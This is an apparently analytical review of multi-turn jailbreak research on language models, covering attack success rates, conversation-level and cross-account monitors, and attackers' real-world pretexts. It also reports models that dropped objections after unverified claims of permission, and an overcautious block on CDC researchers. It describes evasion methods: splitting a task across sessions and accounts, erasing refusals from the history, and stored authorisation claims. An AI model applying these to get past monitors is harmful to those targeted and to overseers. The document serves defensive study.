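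Two careful studies report very different success rates for Crescendo. Novikova and colleagues found that it worked on 4.4% of HarmBench requests to GPT-4o with up to 20 queries. In *MT-JailBench*, it worked on 67.3% with ten exchanges and three judges who all had to agree. Neither the budget nor a lenient judge easily explains the gap. The studies used different implementations and judges, and Novikova and colleagues used attacker models from early 2024. If their implementation of Crescendo was unusually weak, the new attack's advantage is partly due to a weak baseline. Equal budgets make a comparison fair only if each method is also implemented competently.

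### Cisco's tests of closed models

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports multi-turn tests that Cisco ran on 15 closed models. Attack success rates ranged from 7.9% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.3% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off. With reasoning on, Grok's rate fell to 43.5%. The rate was 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, 24.7% for GPT-5.4, and between 11.2% and 16.2% for the five Claude models.

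The choice of model mattered much more than the kind of attack. Averaged over all 15 models, success rates for the five strategy families ranged from 20.0% for Crescendo to 29.9% for role play. Within each strategy family, the gap between the most and least vulnerable models was at least 79 percentage points.

Cisco's figures aren't directly comparable with those from *MT-JailBench*, which are the share of requests that eventually succeed. Conley and Chang report the share of attacks that succeed, and each conversation contains 4.8 attacks on average. Both studies still found Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 much harder to attack than Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast.

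A Cisco test on biological weapons made the news in July 2026. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026), which relied on the Wall Street Journal, reported that the researchers got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to give information about biological weapons within five turns. Amy Chang of Cisco said no model can be completely protected against a sufficiently persistent user.

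The article also gives success rates of 8% to 88%, but these match the range in Cisco's May report for all kinds of harmful request combined, so readers should not treat them as rates for biological weapons. The May data would be a poor basis for a biological weapons rate because most categories contain only five attacks per model, so a single success changes a model's rate in that category by 20 points.

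### Defences that follow the whole conversation

Many safety filters classify each message and reply separately, which suits an attacker who never asks for much at once. A filter can instead keep a running total of risk. In a simple version, the total after turn *t* is:

*s*ₜ = 0.8 *s*ₜ₋₁ + *r*ₜ

Here *r*ₜ is the risk score of the latest exchange, and the factor 0.8 reduces the influence of older ones. Suppose the bookshop's filter raises an alarm when the total passes 1.2, and a customer's questions about the suspects each score 0.3. A filter that blocks only single messages scoring above 0.8 would block none of them, but the running total passes 1.2 on the eighth turn.

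The same rule would stop an honest reader who enjoys discussing suspects. It would also miss a patient attacker whose messages each score 0.2, because the total would never exceed 1.0. Lowering the threshold would catch that attacker but stop more honest readers.

Published defences include Temporal Context Awareness, which tracks cumulative risk across turns, and Neural Barrier Function (NBF), which models how a dialogue develops and is designed to prevent it from becoming unsafe. Zhang and colleagues tested their strongest attack against NBF and two defences that process the text of prompts or replies.

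| Target | No defence | Backtranslation | Aligner | NBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 88.7% | 79.1% | 79.6% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 86.2% | 80.4% | 81.1% |

The figures without a defence come from the wider test of 21 models, so small differences may reflect the conditions of each run. NBF, which follows the dialogue, lowered the success rate by only three to five points and did no better than Aligner, which corrects replies. The results cover one attack on two older models, so they don't rule out better results elsewhere, but they show that access to the conversation history doesn't by itself make a defence effective.

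Zhang and colleagues give no false-alarm rates for these defences, so their value can't be fully assessed. For Anthropic's exchange classifier, by contrast, both the refusal rate on ordinary traffic and the results of bounty programmes are known. False alarms accumulate over a conversation. If a filter wrongly stops 0.5% of harmless turns, independently of each other, it will interrupt about 10% of harmless conversations that last 20 turns.

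Novikova and colleagues proposed, but did not test, a defence against attackers who erase refusals from the conversation history. These attackers depend on an API that accepts whatever history the user sends. A company could keep its own record of refused exchanges, or a short summary of them, and give it to the model or a separate monitor. Attackers could then no longer hide a refusal by deleting it from the next request, although a new account might still give them a clean start.

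The false-alarm rate can also be low on average but high for people whose work resembles an attack. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak.

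## The same request in different formats: paired comparisons

In several studies, conversations succeeded far more often than single prompts, but the conversations usually had other advantages, such as human testers who could adapt to each defence. To find out whether the format itself matters, a researcher has to send the same request in two formats and keep everything else the same.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

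The bookshop's customer could ask the chatbot who was in the house on each of five nights, either in five messages or in one. If the chatbot reveals the culprit only in the five-message conversation, the format may be the reason. The comparison is fair only if both tests use the same wording, model version, judge and settings, such as temperature, reasoning mode, system prompt and filters.

Each format should also get the same number of chances, but what counts as a chance is harder to define. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) counts calls to the target model, so a conversation gets one attempt of at most five turns and PAIR gets up to five queries. But each PAIR query asks for a complete harmful answer, while the early turns of a conversation usually don't. Counting attempts instead would give PAIR only one query. The choice matters because a smaller budget can cut an attack's successes by more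 than half, as Zhang and colleagues found.

A judge can also unintentionally treat the formats differently. If it receives only the last reply, it scores just one of the five answers from the conversation but all five from the single message.

Two formats with similar success rates may still succeed on different requests. Suppose that out of 100 requests, 15 work in both formats, 10 only as a conversation and 5 only as a single message. The success rates are 25% for conversations and 20% for single messages, but a tester who sent only single messages would miss a third of the 30 requests that work in at least one format.

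### Identical wording, whole or in pieces

Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, compared prompts that differed almost only in format. They disguised harmful requests with a word code, because undisguised ones almost never worked, and sent each prompt both as a single message and split across several. They labelled the replies from eight OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models by hand.

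Over 382 test cases, the single messages succeeded 21.0% of the time and the conversations 24.1%. Among cases where the model understood the question, the rates were 28.7% and 36.1%, so the overall rates understated the difference by including cases where the model failed to decode the request.

The models also differed in ways the averages don't show. Of the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus in at least one format, 41.7% worked only as a conversation and 8.3% only as a single message. On GPT-3.5, a third worked only as a single message and none only as a conversation.

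Some of these mismatches are probably due to chance, because Gibbs and colleagues ran each prompt only once per format. If each format succeeds half the time, independently of the other, two-thirds of the attacks that work at least once will work in only one format. Chance alone wouldn't consistently favour conversations, as the Claude 3 Opus results seem to. But those percentages could come from as few as twelve attacks, with five working only as conversations and one only as a single prompt. Six tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time.

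Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Jigsaw Puzzles*, found a much larger effect on one model. Their attack breaks a harmful question into fragments and asks the model to reassemble and answer it. They delivered the same instructions and fragments in three ways: in one message, in one message written as a script of a conversation with typical model replies, and in a real conversation. They tried each of 189 questions five times and used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to judge the responses. The table gives the success rate per attempt.

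| Model | Plain question | One message | Scripted conversation in one message | Real conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 10.9% | 17.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.0% | 38.5% | 89.1% | 86.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.04% | 35.1% | 44.5% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.9% | 90.5% | 92.0% | 93.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.6% | 87.9% | 86.9% | 86.9% |

On GPT-4o mini, a script pasted into a single message worked as well as a real conversation, which suggests that the layout of a dialogue was enough. On GPT-4o, the real conversation worked six times as often as the single message. This could be because the real conversation had genuine role markers or because GPT-4o had written the earlier replies itself, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

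The format made almost no difference on GPT-4 Turbo. When Yang and colleagues sent the instructions and then the complete harmful question, instead of splitting it into fragments, the attack still worked 91.6% of the time. It probably succeeded there mostly because of the instructions, which prescribe how the answer should begin, much like prefix injection. On GPT-4o, the unbroken question worked only 6.6% of the time.

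GPT-4o sometimes refused just before the final message. When Yang and colleagues replaced that refusal in the conversation history with a cooperative reply, the success rate rose from 66.8% to 86.3%, with the user's messages unchanged. A real conversation therefore helps an attacker only while the model's replies stay cooperative.

### Folding successful conversations into one prompt

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, took the 537 successful conversations from Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, removed the model's replies and put each conversation's user messages into a single prompt. They call the method M2S, for "multi-turn to single-turn". They tried three fixed layouts and compared them with the original messages, sent one at a time to the same models.

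A reply counted as a success if it scored at least 0.25 out of 1 on StrongREJECT. This threshold is low, since even the bookshop chatbot's vague hint about the culprit scored 0.5. The last two columns of the table count only replies with the maximum score of 1.

| Model | Conversation | Single prompt, range of three layouts | Best of the three for each request | Conversation, maximum score | Single prompt, maximum score |
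|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% | 39.3% | 33.0–44.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% | 13.6% | 12.1–13.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% | 31.7% | 15.6–22.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% | 16.0% | 10.1–11.2% |

Ha and colleagues emphasise the gains of 3.6 to 17.5 percentage points in the best-of-three column, where the single prompt gets three chances, one per layout, and the conversation gets one. When each layout is compared with the conversation separately, the single prompt did better in six of the twelve combinations of model and layout and worse in the other six, with an average gain of just under two points.

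The extra attempts explain all of the gain on Llama 3 and nearly all of it on GPT-4o mini, where no single layout did noticeably better than the conversation. On GPT-4o and Mistral, a single layout beat the conversation by 14.3 and 8.7 points respectively, so extra attempts can't fully explain the gain.

Folding usually made complete answers less common. Only two of the twelve combinations produced more replies with the maximum score than the conversation did. This may be because the model has to answer several questions in one reply. The judge read only the last reply of each conversation, so it would have missed anything harmful the model had said earlier.

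The results for safety filters follow the same pattern. Llama Guard 3 missed 66.1% of the original conversations but 56.6% to 58.5% of the folded prompts, depending on the layout. Only the best-of-three figure, 71.0%, supports the paper's claim that folding helps attacks get past a filter.

Folding multi-turn conversations into single prompts reduced the average input from 2,732 tokens to 1,096, partly because the single prompts leave out the model's replies. Irrelevant distracting instructions became more effective, while asking the model to continue after a refusal became less effective, presumably because a single prompt contains no refusal to continue from.

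Professional testers had already made the original conversations work on other models by reading the replies and adjusting their messages. The folded prompts therefore contain material that had already been tested. Ha and colleagues show that such material often still works after a change of format, but not that someone who began with a single prompt would have found it. The replayed conversations were at a disadvantage because each message responded to something a different model had said.

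*X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S* (2025) later searched automatically for better layouts. It draws on 268,403 conversations from 12 sources, so it depends less on one set of successful attacks. However, nearly two-thirds of the conversations come from Anthropic's data for training models to be helpful, so most of the pool isn't jailbreaks.

### Longer scripts for the same harmful goals

In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 10,389 scripted attacks of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful goals. They trained language models to write the scripts and kept the scripts that succeeded often enough against four open models. When they compared these with single prompts for the same goals, success increased with the number of turns. In the categories where single prompts did worst, six-turn scripts raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

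Song and colleagues describe this as "benign" prompts becoming attacks in conversation. They call the prompts "benign" because single prompts in those categories seldom got harmful answers, but the goals were still harmful.

The 44.8-point gap exaggerates the effect of the format. Different programs wrote the single prompts and the multi-turn scripts, and only the scripts had passed a test of whether they worked. Choosing the categories with the lowest single-turn results also widens the gap, because some of those results were probably low by chance.

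A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix avoids most of these problems. Song and colleagues sent 50 new harmful requests in their original single-turn form. They also had their trained models write scripts for the same goals, and did not discard the weak scripts.

| Model | Original single prompt | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
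| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

The advantage of two to six turns shrank to between 3 and 13 points, and further turns added little or nothing. This comparison still favours conversations, because a model trained to attack wrote their scripts but not the single prompts.

The choice of judge affected the measured success rate more than the number of turns did. On the full benchmark with the DeepSeek model, Llama Guard counted 83.3% of attacks as successes and GPT-4o mini counted 26.6%. People who checked a sample of that model's replies agreed with Llama Guard 77% of the time and with the GPT judge 13% of the time, but Llama Guard also flagged 60% of the replies that people considered harmless. For CoSafe, an older set of scripted conversations, the two judges' success rates on GPT-5 were 0.6% and 51.9%.

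### Cisco's two sets of tests

Cisco's May 2026 report on closed models covers much newer systems. Conley and Chang compared 30,090 single-turn prompts (2,006 for each of 15 models) with 6,986 multi-turn attacks. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. The table shows some of the largest changes and two of the models that best resisted single prompts.

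| Model | Single prompts | Conversations | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

For eight of the 15 models, the two rates differed by more than 15 points. Gemini 3 Pro ranks well ahead of Nova 2 Lite in the single-turn results but behind it in the multi-turn results.

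The two sets of tests contain different prompts, so these differences don't measure the effect of the format. Conley and Chang call their approach "comparative rather than causal". Cisco's researchers also chose the prompts partly for their high success rates, and the report reuses the labels from Cisco's testing without rechecking them. Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits from a finding that standard single-turn benchmarks miss serious weaknesses.

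Sampling error can't explain the largest changes. Each model faced about 466 attacks in about 97 conversations. If attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the margin of error for a rate near 50% could be close to 10 points rather than 5, but that is still far smaller than a 55-point change.

A difference in overall difficulty can't explain them either. Every model received the same single-turn prompts, and if the multi-turn tests had been harder or easier overall, all 15 rates should have moved in the same direction. The subject matter still could. Hate speech, profanity and specialised advice had the highest success rates among the single prompts, so the Nova models may be weak on particular topics rather than on single messages. Cisco would have to send the same requests in both formats to separate these explanations.

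### The effect of reasoning mode

Developers can often switch a model's reasoning on or off, and this setting can change the success rate as much as the format does.

Cisco ran the same attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning. Reasoning cut the multi-turn attack success rate by 44.83 percentage points, or about half, and the single-turn rate by 10.17 points, or about 30%. The gap between the two formats shrank from 54 points to 19.

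*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) found an even larger drop. TEMPEST is an automated multi-turn attack that runs several conversations about the same request at once and abandons the unpromising ones. Young tested it on ten models with 100 harmful requests each, allowing up to six conversation branches of up to five turns. It succeeded on 97% of requests to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and 42% of requests to Kimi K2 Thinking. Young treats these as the same model with reasoning off and on, but Moonshot released them separately, so differences in training may account for part of the gap.

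The results in SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) point the other way. The South Korean company tested its own model, A.X K2, and three others on 224 harmful Korean prompts, 78% of them multi-turn, with GPT-5 as the judge. Reasoning nearly tripled the attack success rate on A.X K2 but made one of the other models considerably safer.

| Model | Test | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change in points |
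|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking | TEMPEST | 97.0% | 42.0% | −55.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Cisco, conversations | 88.3% | 43.5% | −44.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | Korean prompts | 66.1% | 40.6% | −25.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | Korean prompts | 21.9% | 21.0% | −0.9 |
| A.X K1 | Korean prompts | 59.4% | 65.2% | +5.8 |
| A.X K2 | Korean prompts | 12.1% | 33.9% | +21.8 |

Young suggests that reasoning helps a model recognise ordinary attacks but makes it more vulnerable to attacks designed to hijack the reasoning. This doesn't easily explain A.X K2's result, because its testers wrote general red-team prompts and the same prompts became less effective against GLM-5.1. SK Telecom proposes that the effect depends on how a model's safety training is divided between the reasoning and the final answer. A lack of training in reasoning mode is an unlikely cause, since A.X K2's reinforcement learning used both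 modes about equally.

The scoring may have contributed. The Korean test counts an attack as failed if the reply doesn't follow the user's instructions properly. If reasoning makes A.X K2 better at following instructions, some attacks that would otherwise fail because of a poor reply would count as successes, even if the model didn't refuse less often. The report doesn't give the refusal rates needed to check this.

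The three large improvements all came from models that were very vulnerable without reasoning and so had the most room to improve. A.X K1 was nearly as vulnerable but got slightly worse with reasoning, so a high starting rate doesn't guarantee a benefit. These results support testing each model with and without reasoning, but they don't show that reasoning makes models safer in general.

Young's study also shows that the label "multi-turn" can be misleading. TEMPEST succeeded on 83.9% of requests overall. On Mistral Large 3 and Gemma 3 12B, it needed an average of 1.0 and 1.1 turns, so almost every success came on the first message. On the more resistant models, it averaged between 10 and 23 turns, counted over several branches.

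The study had no single-turn condition of its own, and its figures for PAIR and TAP come from earlier work on other models. One model, DeepSeek V3.1, served as the attacker, the main judge and one of the targets. In a sample of 500 conversations, its verdicts matched Llama Guard 3's 78.8% of the time, and when they differed, it was usually DeepSeek's verdict that counted the attack as a success.

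### Why the results disagree

The studies that compared formats directly differ in what they held constant.

| Study | Same harmful goals | Same wording | Chances for each format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs and colleagues | Yes | Yes | One each |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Five each |
| Ha and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in a new layout | One each, but three for the single prompt in the main result |
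| Song and colleagues | Yes | No | One each, after selection of the multi-turn scripts |
| Conley and Chang | No | No | One per prompt, but several attacks per conversation |

Keeping only the conversations that worked can make two equally effective formats look different. Suppose both formats work on any request 30% of the time, purely by luck. If a researcher writes 100 conversations and keeps the 30 that worked, the kept set has a 100% success rate, while new single prompts for the same 30 requests will succeed 30% of the time. Running the selected conversations again, as Song and colleagues did, removes the effect of luck, but the conversations still have an advantage because the weak scripts were discarded.

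Differences between models explain only some of the remaining disagreement, because GPT-4o gave opposite results in two studies. Yang and colleagues found it far more vulnerable in a real conversation, while Ha and colleagues found it more vulnerable to two of the three single-prompt layouts. The two papers may have used different versions of GPT-4o, but their attacks also use the conversation for different purposes. The fragments in Yang and colleagues' *Jigsaw Puzzles* look harmless only while they are apart, so putting them in one message exposes the request. The testers' conversations in Ha and colleagues' study consist of ordinary sentences, which a model can follow equally well in a list.

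Neither format is generally stronger. Which works better depends on what the separate turns add to the attack and how the model handles them. The strongest evidence comes from experiments that kept the wording the same, all of which used models from 2024 or earlier. Cisco's results suggest that newer models also differ in which format they resist better, but nobody has yet confirmed this by sending those models identical requests in both formats.

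## What attackers do in practice: logs, conversations and threat reports

Experiments can show which formats work, but not which ones attackers choose. Evidence about their choices comes from prompt logs left on attackers' computers, reports by the companies whose models they misused, public collections of conversations, and surveys. Each source covers a different group of people, and none covers attackers who succeeded unnoticed.

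### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor keep a record of prompts on the user's computer. In August 2026, Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published an analysis of a large collection of these logs. Users usually just claimed to have permission, and Talos found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate disguise.

One of the most common claims was that the user owned the equipment under attack. Other users said they were taking part in a capture-the-flag competition, in which people break into practice systems, or a software bug bounty programme. Some split risky work across several sessions and files. Others wrote a general authorisation into files that the tool reads in every session, so they didn't have to repeat the claim.

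Most of these are direct requests with a cover story, similar to the authority prompts that Meincke and colleagues tested. The stored authorisation is harder to classify because the request can be plain while the text that makes the model comply is already in its context window.

In long projects, refusals often came too late. One person who claimed to be testing a home network's defences got a model to build a tool for flooding targets with traffic. The model's objections grew stronger as the real purpose became clear, but it had already delivered a basic version. The person seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs. In another case, a model objected that a bulk email campaign was close to phishing, then dropped the objection when the user claimed, without evidence, that the recipients had once joined the user's website.

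A third person's model kept refusing, so they switched to an uncensored one, which did the work. A test of the first model would correctly record a failed attack, although the attacker still got what they wanted.

Models sometimes refused. When one apparent novice asked for tests of a company's systems, the model often would not proceed without proof of authorisation, although the user sometimes changed its answer by repeating that the work was for a bug bounty.

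The logs can't provide success rates, partly because Talos often couldn't tell criminals from security professionals working with permission. One set of files seemed to belong to a genuine bug bounty researcher who had documented more than 40 findings with a model's help.

The collection also depends on attackers' mistakes. It leaves out people who deleted their logs or used software that keeps none. Careless attackers aren't necessarily unskilled, since the collection includes material from Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran attacks over several months without human help during each operation. Cisco has a commercial interest here too, because it sells security products.

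### What model providers report

Providers can observe attackers who leave no evidence on their own machines. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had posed as security researchers and as students in capture-the-flag competitions. In one case Google describes, an attacker asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised system, and Gemini refused. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a competition, received useful information, and kept using the same story for several weeks.

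Both 2026 editions of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describe similar cover stories. In the February edition, a Chinese group invented a scenario about a researcher trying out a security tool. According to the May edition, attackers often tell Gemini to act as a security expert. But like everyone else, attackers most commonly use language models for research and troubleshooting. Many of those prompts need no jailbreak, because the questions look harmless when their purpose isn't stated.

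Malware can also send such requests. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a program that sends Gemini fixed prompts requesting short pieces of code and uses the replies to download and run other malware. The group judged that such a prompt would be unlikely to look malicious by itself.

Google's account of its safeguards is more favourable than Talos's. For example, another Chinese group used Gemini several days a week for coding and research, but Gemini refused its attempts to create prohibited tools. Part of the difference may be real, since Talos studied several companies' models and Google studied mainly its own. Google also has an interest in reporting that its safeguards work.

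*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's largest study, covers what attackers wanted more than how they asked for it. The company analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware, but only 6.5% had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The share of accounts Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the period to 56.1% in the second, which may partly reflect better detection.

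About 80% of these accounts had misused Claude Code. Research on jailbreaks mostly uses chats that end in a written answer, whereas a coding agent can read files, run programs and continue a project for weeks. The percentage doesn't describe all misuse of Claude, because Guru and colleagues chose accounts whose activity they knew well enough to classify.

Providers can report only what they detect. A pretext that gets past a model may also get past the classifier that monitors it, so the most successful pretexts could be the most underrepresented in their reports. Google was able to disrupt some groups because of their own security failures, so its reports, like Talos's logs, are partly skewed towards careless attackers.

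### Ordinary users and public conversations

Many ordinary chatbot users have tried to get around a refusal. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a June and July 2024 survey of 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least once a week. About 28% had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had at first refused, half of them more than once. About 36% of the adults in the original sample were weekly users, so roughly one adult in ten had tried this.

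Entertainment, curiosity about the chatbot's limits and the wish for specific information were about equally common motives. One respondent wanted help with a gory scene in a book, and another thought the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. The survey didn't check what people had asked for or whether their attempts worked, and some respondents may have been unwilling to admit trying. It also found that 39% of those who used chatbots at work had uploaded material they hadn't created, which creates a risk of prompt injection rather than jailbreaks.

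Earlier research on ordinary users focused on prompts they had shared. Shen and colleagues collected "Do Anything Now" prompts, role-play texts that told ChatGPT to act as a character without restrictions. Their collection showed that jailbreaks circulated outside laboratories, but collections of this kind favour texts that people found worth copying and would miss someone who merely claimed to own a server.

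Collections of whole conversations avoid part of this problem. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combined 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets, two of them from the hacker conference DEF CON. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's and the assistant's text as toxic, and as an unsuccessful one if it rated only the user's text as toxic. This gave 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures.

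They then compared the complexity of jailbreaks and normal conversations in a sample of 103,981, using measures such as vocabulary, readability and how far software could compress the text. Of 36 comparisons, 33 showed negligible differences. The largest difference was in length, with an effect size of 0.20, which means that a randomly chosen successful jailbreak is longer than a randomly chosen normal conversation about 60% of the time.

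Creo and colleagues conclude that there is a practical limit to how complex human users' jailbreaks become. In the one dataset that covered a long enough period to show changes over time, users' messages became neither more complex nor more toxic. The assistant's replies became less toxic in June 2023, probably because of a model update. The researchers warn that publishing more sophisticated attacks could upset this balance.

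The study uses toxic language to identify jailbreaks, so it could count a polite request for help with a cyberattack as normal and an exchange of crude jokes as a successful jailbreak. The datasets also contain conversations that people knowingly shared or held at public events, which a criminal would probably avoid. The result is therefore better evidence about rude or provocative conversations than about serious misuse.

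### Why the records contain no suffixes

Much of the research literature concerns adversarial suffixes, but Talos found no comparable technique in its logs, and the pretexts that Google describes are in ordinary language. A likely reason is that a GCG search can take hours, while an attacker can claim to own a server in one sentence.

Some attackers may use optimised suffixes even though none appear in the logs. If 3% of all attackers used them, a random sample of 100 attackers would still include none of them about 5% of the time (0.97^100). The real collections aren't random, and they probably underrepresent the attackers most likely to run an optimisation algorithm. Someone who sends suffixes from their own program might also leave no record in a coding tool.

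Averages over large datasets can't rule out rare techniques either. If one jailbreak in a thousand contained a suffix, the complexity measures that Creo and colleagues used would hardly change.

Attackers' habits also depend on current safeguards. They have little reason to use a method that takes more work while a false claim of permission succeeds, but they might switch methods if models required proof. Suffix experiments still help show how a model behaves under a determined attack, but they are a poor guide to the attacks a provider will see most often.

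Ownership claims may be common in the logs because they work well or because they take no effort to try, so a tactic's popularity there isn't evidence of a high success rate.

### Why one conversation is not enough

Splitting a task across sessions has the clearest consequences for testing, because a judge that scores each chat separately can miss the attack. Suppose the detective novel has twelve suspects, and a customer uses five separate chats to ask who was in the house on each of five nights. Each answer lists six names, but only the culprit is on all five lists. The judge would score every answer as harmless, giving an attack success rate of zero, although the customer now knows the culprit.

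The judge can detect this kind of splitting only if it is given a record that the same person received all five answers, because none of the five conversations contains the secret. A better judge of single conversations wouldn't solve this, and a filter that follows a whole conversation can detect splitting only within that conversation.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered an espionage campaign in 2025 by combining evidence from separate Claude Code sessions. The attackers had targeted about thirty organisations, using software that divided the work into small tasks that looked defensive. Guru and colleagues gave the campaign their maximum risk score, although it used about as many techniques as many medium-risk accounts. It differed from those accounts in how the attackers' software linked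 the steps together.

People who ask separate questions aren't always trying to avoid detection. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) discusses the man who set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT several factual questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, instead of asking how to build a bomb. The paper treats this as an example of splitting, but he may simply have asked about things he didn't know.

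To measure how much splitting helps, they wrote 50 biology questions that well-protected models usually refuse and weak models usually get wrong. In the splitting attack, a weak model without safeguards broke each question into harmless ones, put those to the stronger model, and used the replies to choose an answer. Each method could call the stronger model up to twelve times per question. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly.

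| Stronger model | Direct request | PAIR | Crescendo | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 13.3% | 13.0% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 35.3% | 20.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 62.7% | 52.7% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.0% | 86.0% | 82.0% |

Splitting had the largest advantage on the two models that most reliably refused the direct question. On Gemini, which often answered the direct question, splitting did slightly worse than the jailbreaks. The questions were multiple choice, so some correct answers may be guesses. Guessing favours splitting because the weak model can always choose an option, while a refusal counts as wrong. But guessing can't explain the whole effect, because in a separate test with GPT-4.1, accuracy rose as the weak model asked more sub-questions.

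### Detection from a user's history

Brown and colleagues also tested how well classifiers could recognise the sub-questions. They measured this by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the sub-questions. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

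A provider can judge a user's whole history, but an attacker can hide the important questions among harmless ones. If one message in twenty is part of an attack, a monitor that reads the last 20 messages will see only one attack message at a time. A monitor that keeps the 20 most suspicious messages out of 400 could have all 20 attack messages together, provided it scores them above the harmless ones.

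The researchers built a monitor of this second kind, which kept up to 30 messages per user. With Llama 3 70B as the classifier, the AUC rose from 0.71 for classifying single prompts to 0.86 for classifying users. With the specially trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Large numbers of harmless messages still caused many false alarms, and the method works only if the provider can link all the messages to one user.

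### Detection across accounts

Attackers can avoid that link by using several accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May report describes tools that automatically open new accounts, and others that pool many accounts behind a single connection. This makes it harder for a provider to tell how many people are sending the requests.

Brown and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor designed for this problem. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then groups requests with similar content, even if they came from different accounts. If a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether they belong to one attack. The system adds almost no delay for about 99% of requests.

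The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks, each split across accounts, among records of harmless coding and web tasks. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked at least one of its requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
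| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The cross-account monitor caught more attacks for a similar number of false alarms, but its false-alarm rate of 1.47% is high for a large service. With 27,200 harmless conversations and 272 harmful ones, that rate means blocking about 400 harmless conversations. Real attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, so false alarms would outnumber them by an even larger ratio.

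Six testers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, using 1,159 user identities. They could see its scores and how it grouped their requests. They found that rewording could split one attack across several groups, so the researchers changed the grouping method. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because testers reused variations of the same prompt under different identities. An attacker who reuses a successful pretext for weeks, like the one Google described, might produce a similar pattern of requests.

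Detection is much harder when honest users make the same requests as attackers. If five new accounts each ask the bookshop's chatbot about a different night, they may belong to five readers or to one person who will compare the answers. The requests are identical in both cases, so the provider can't distinguish the two by analysing the requests alone.

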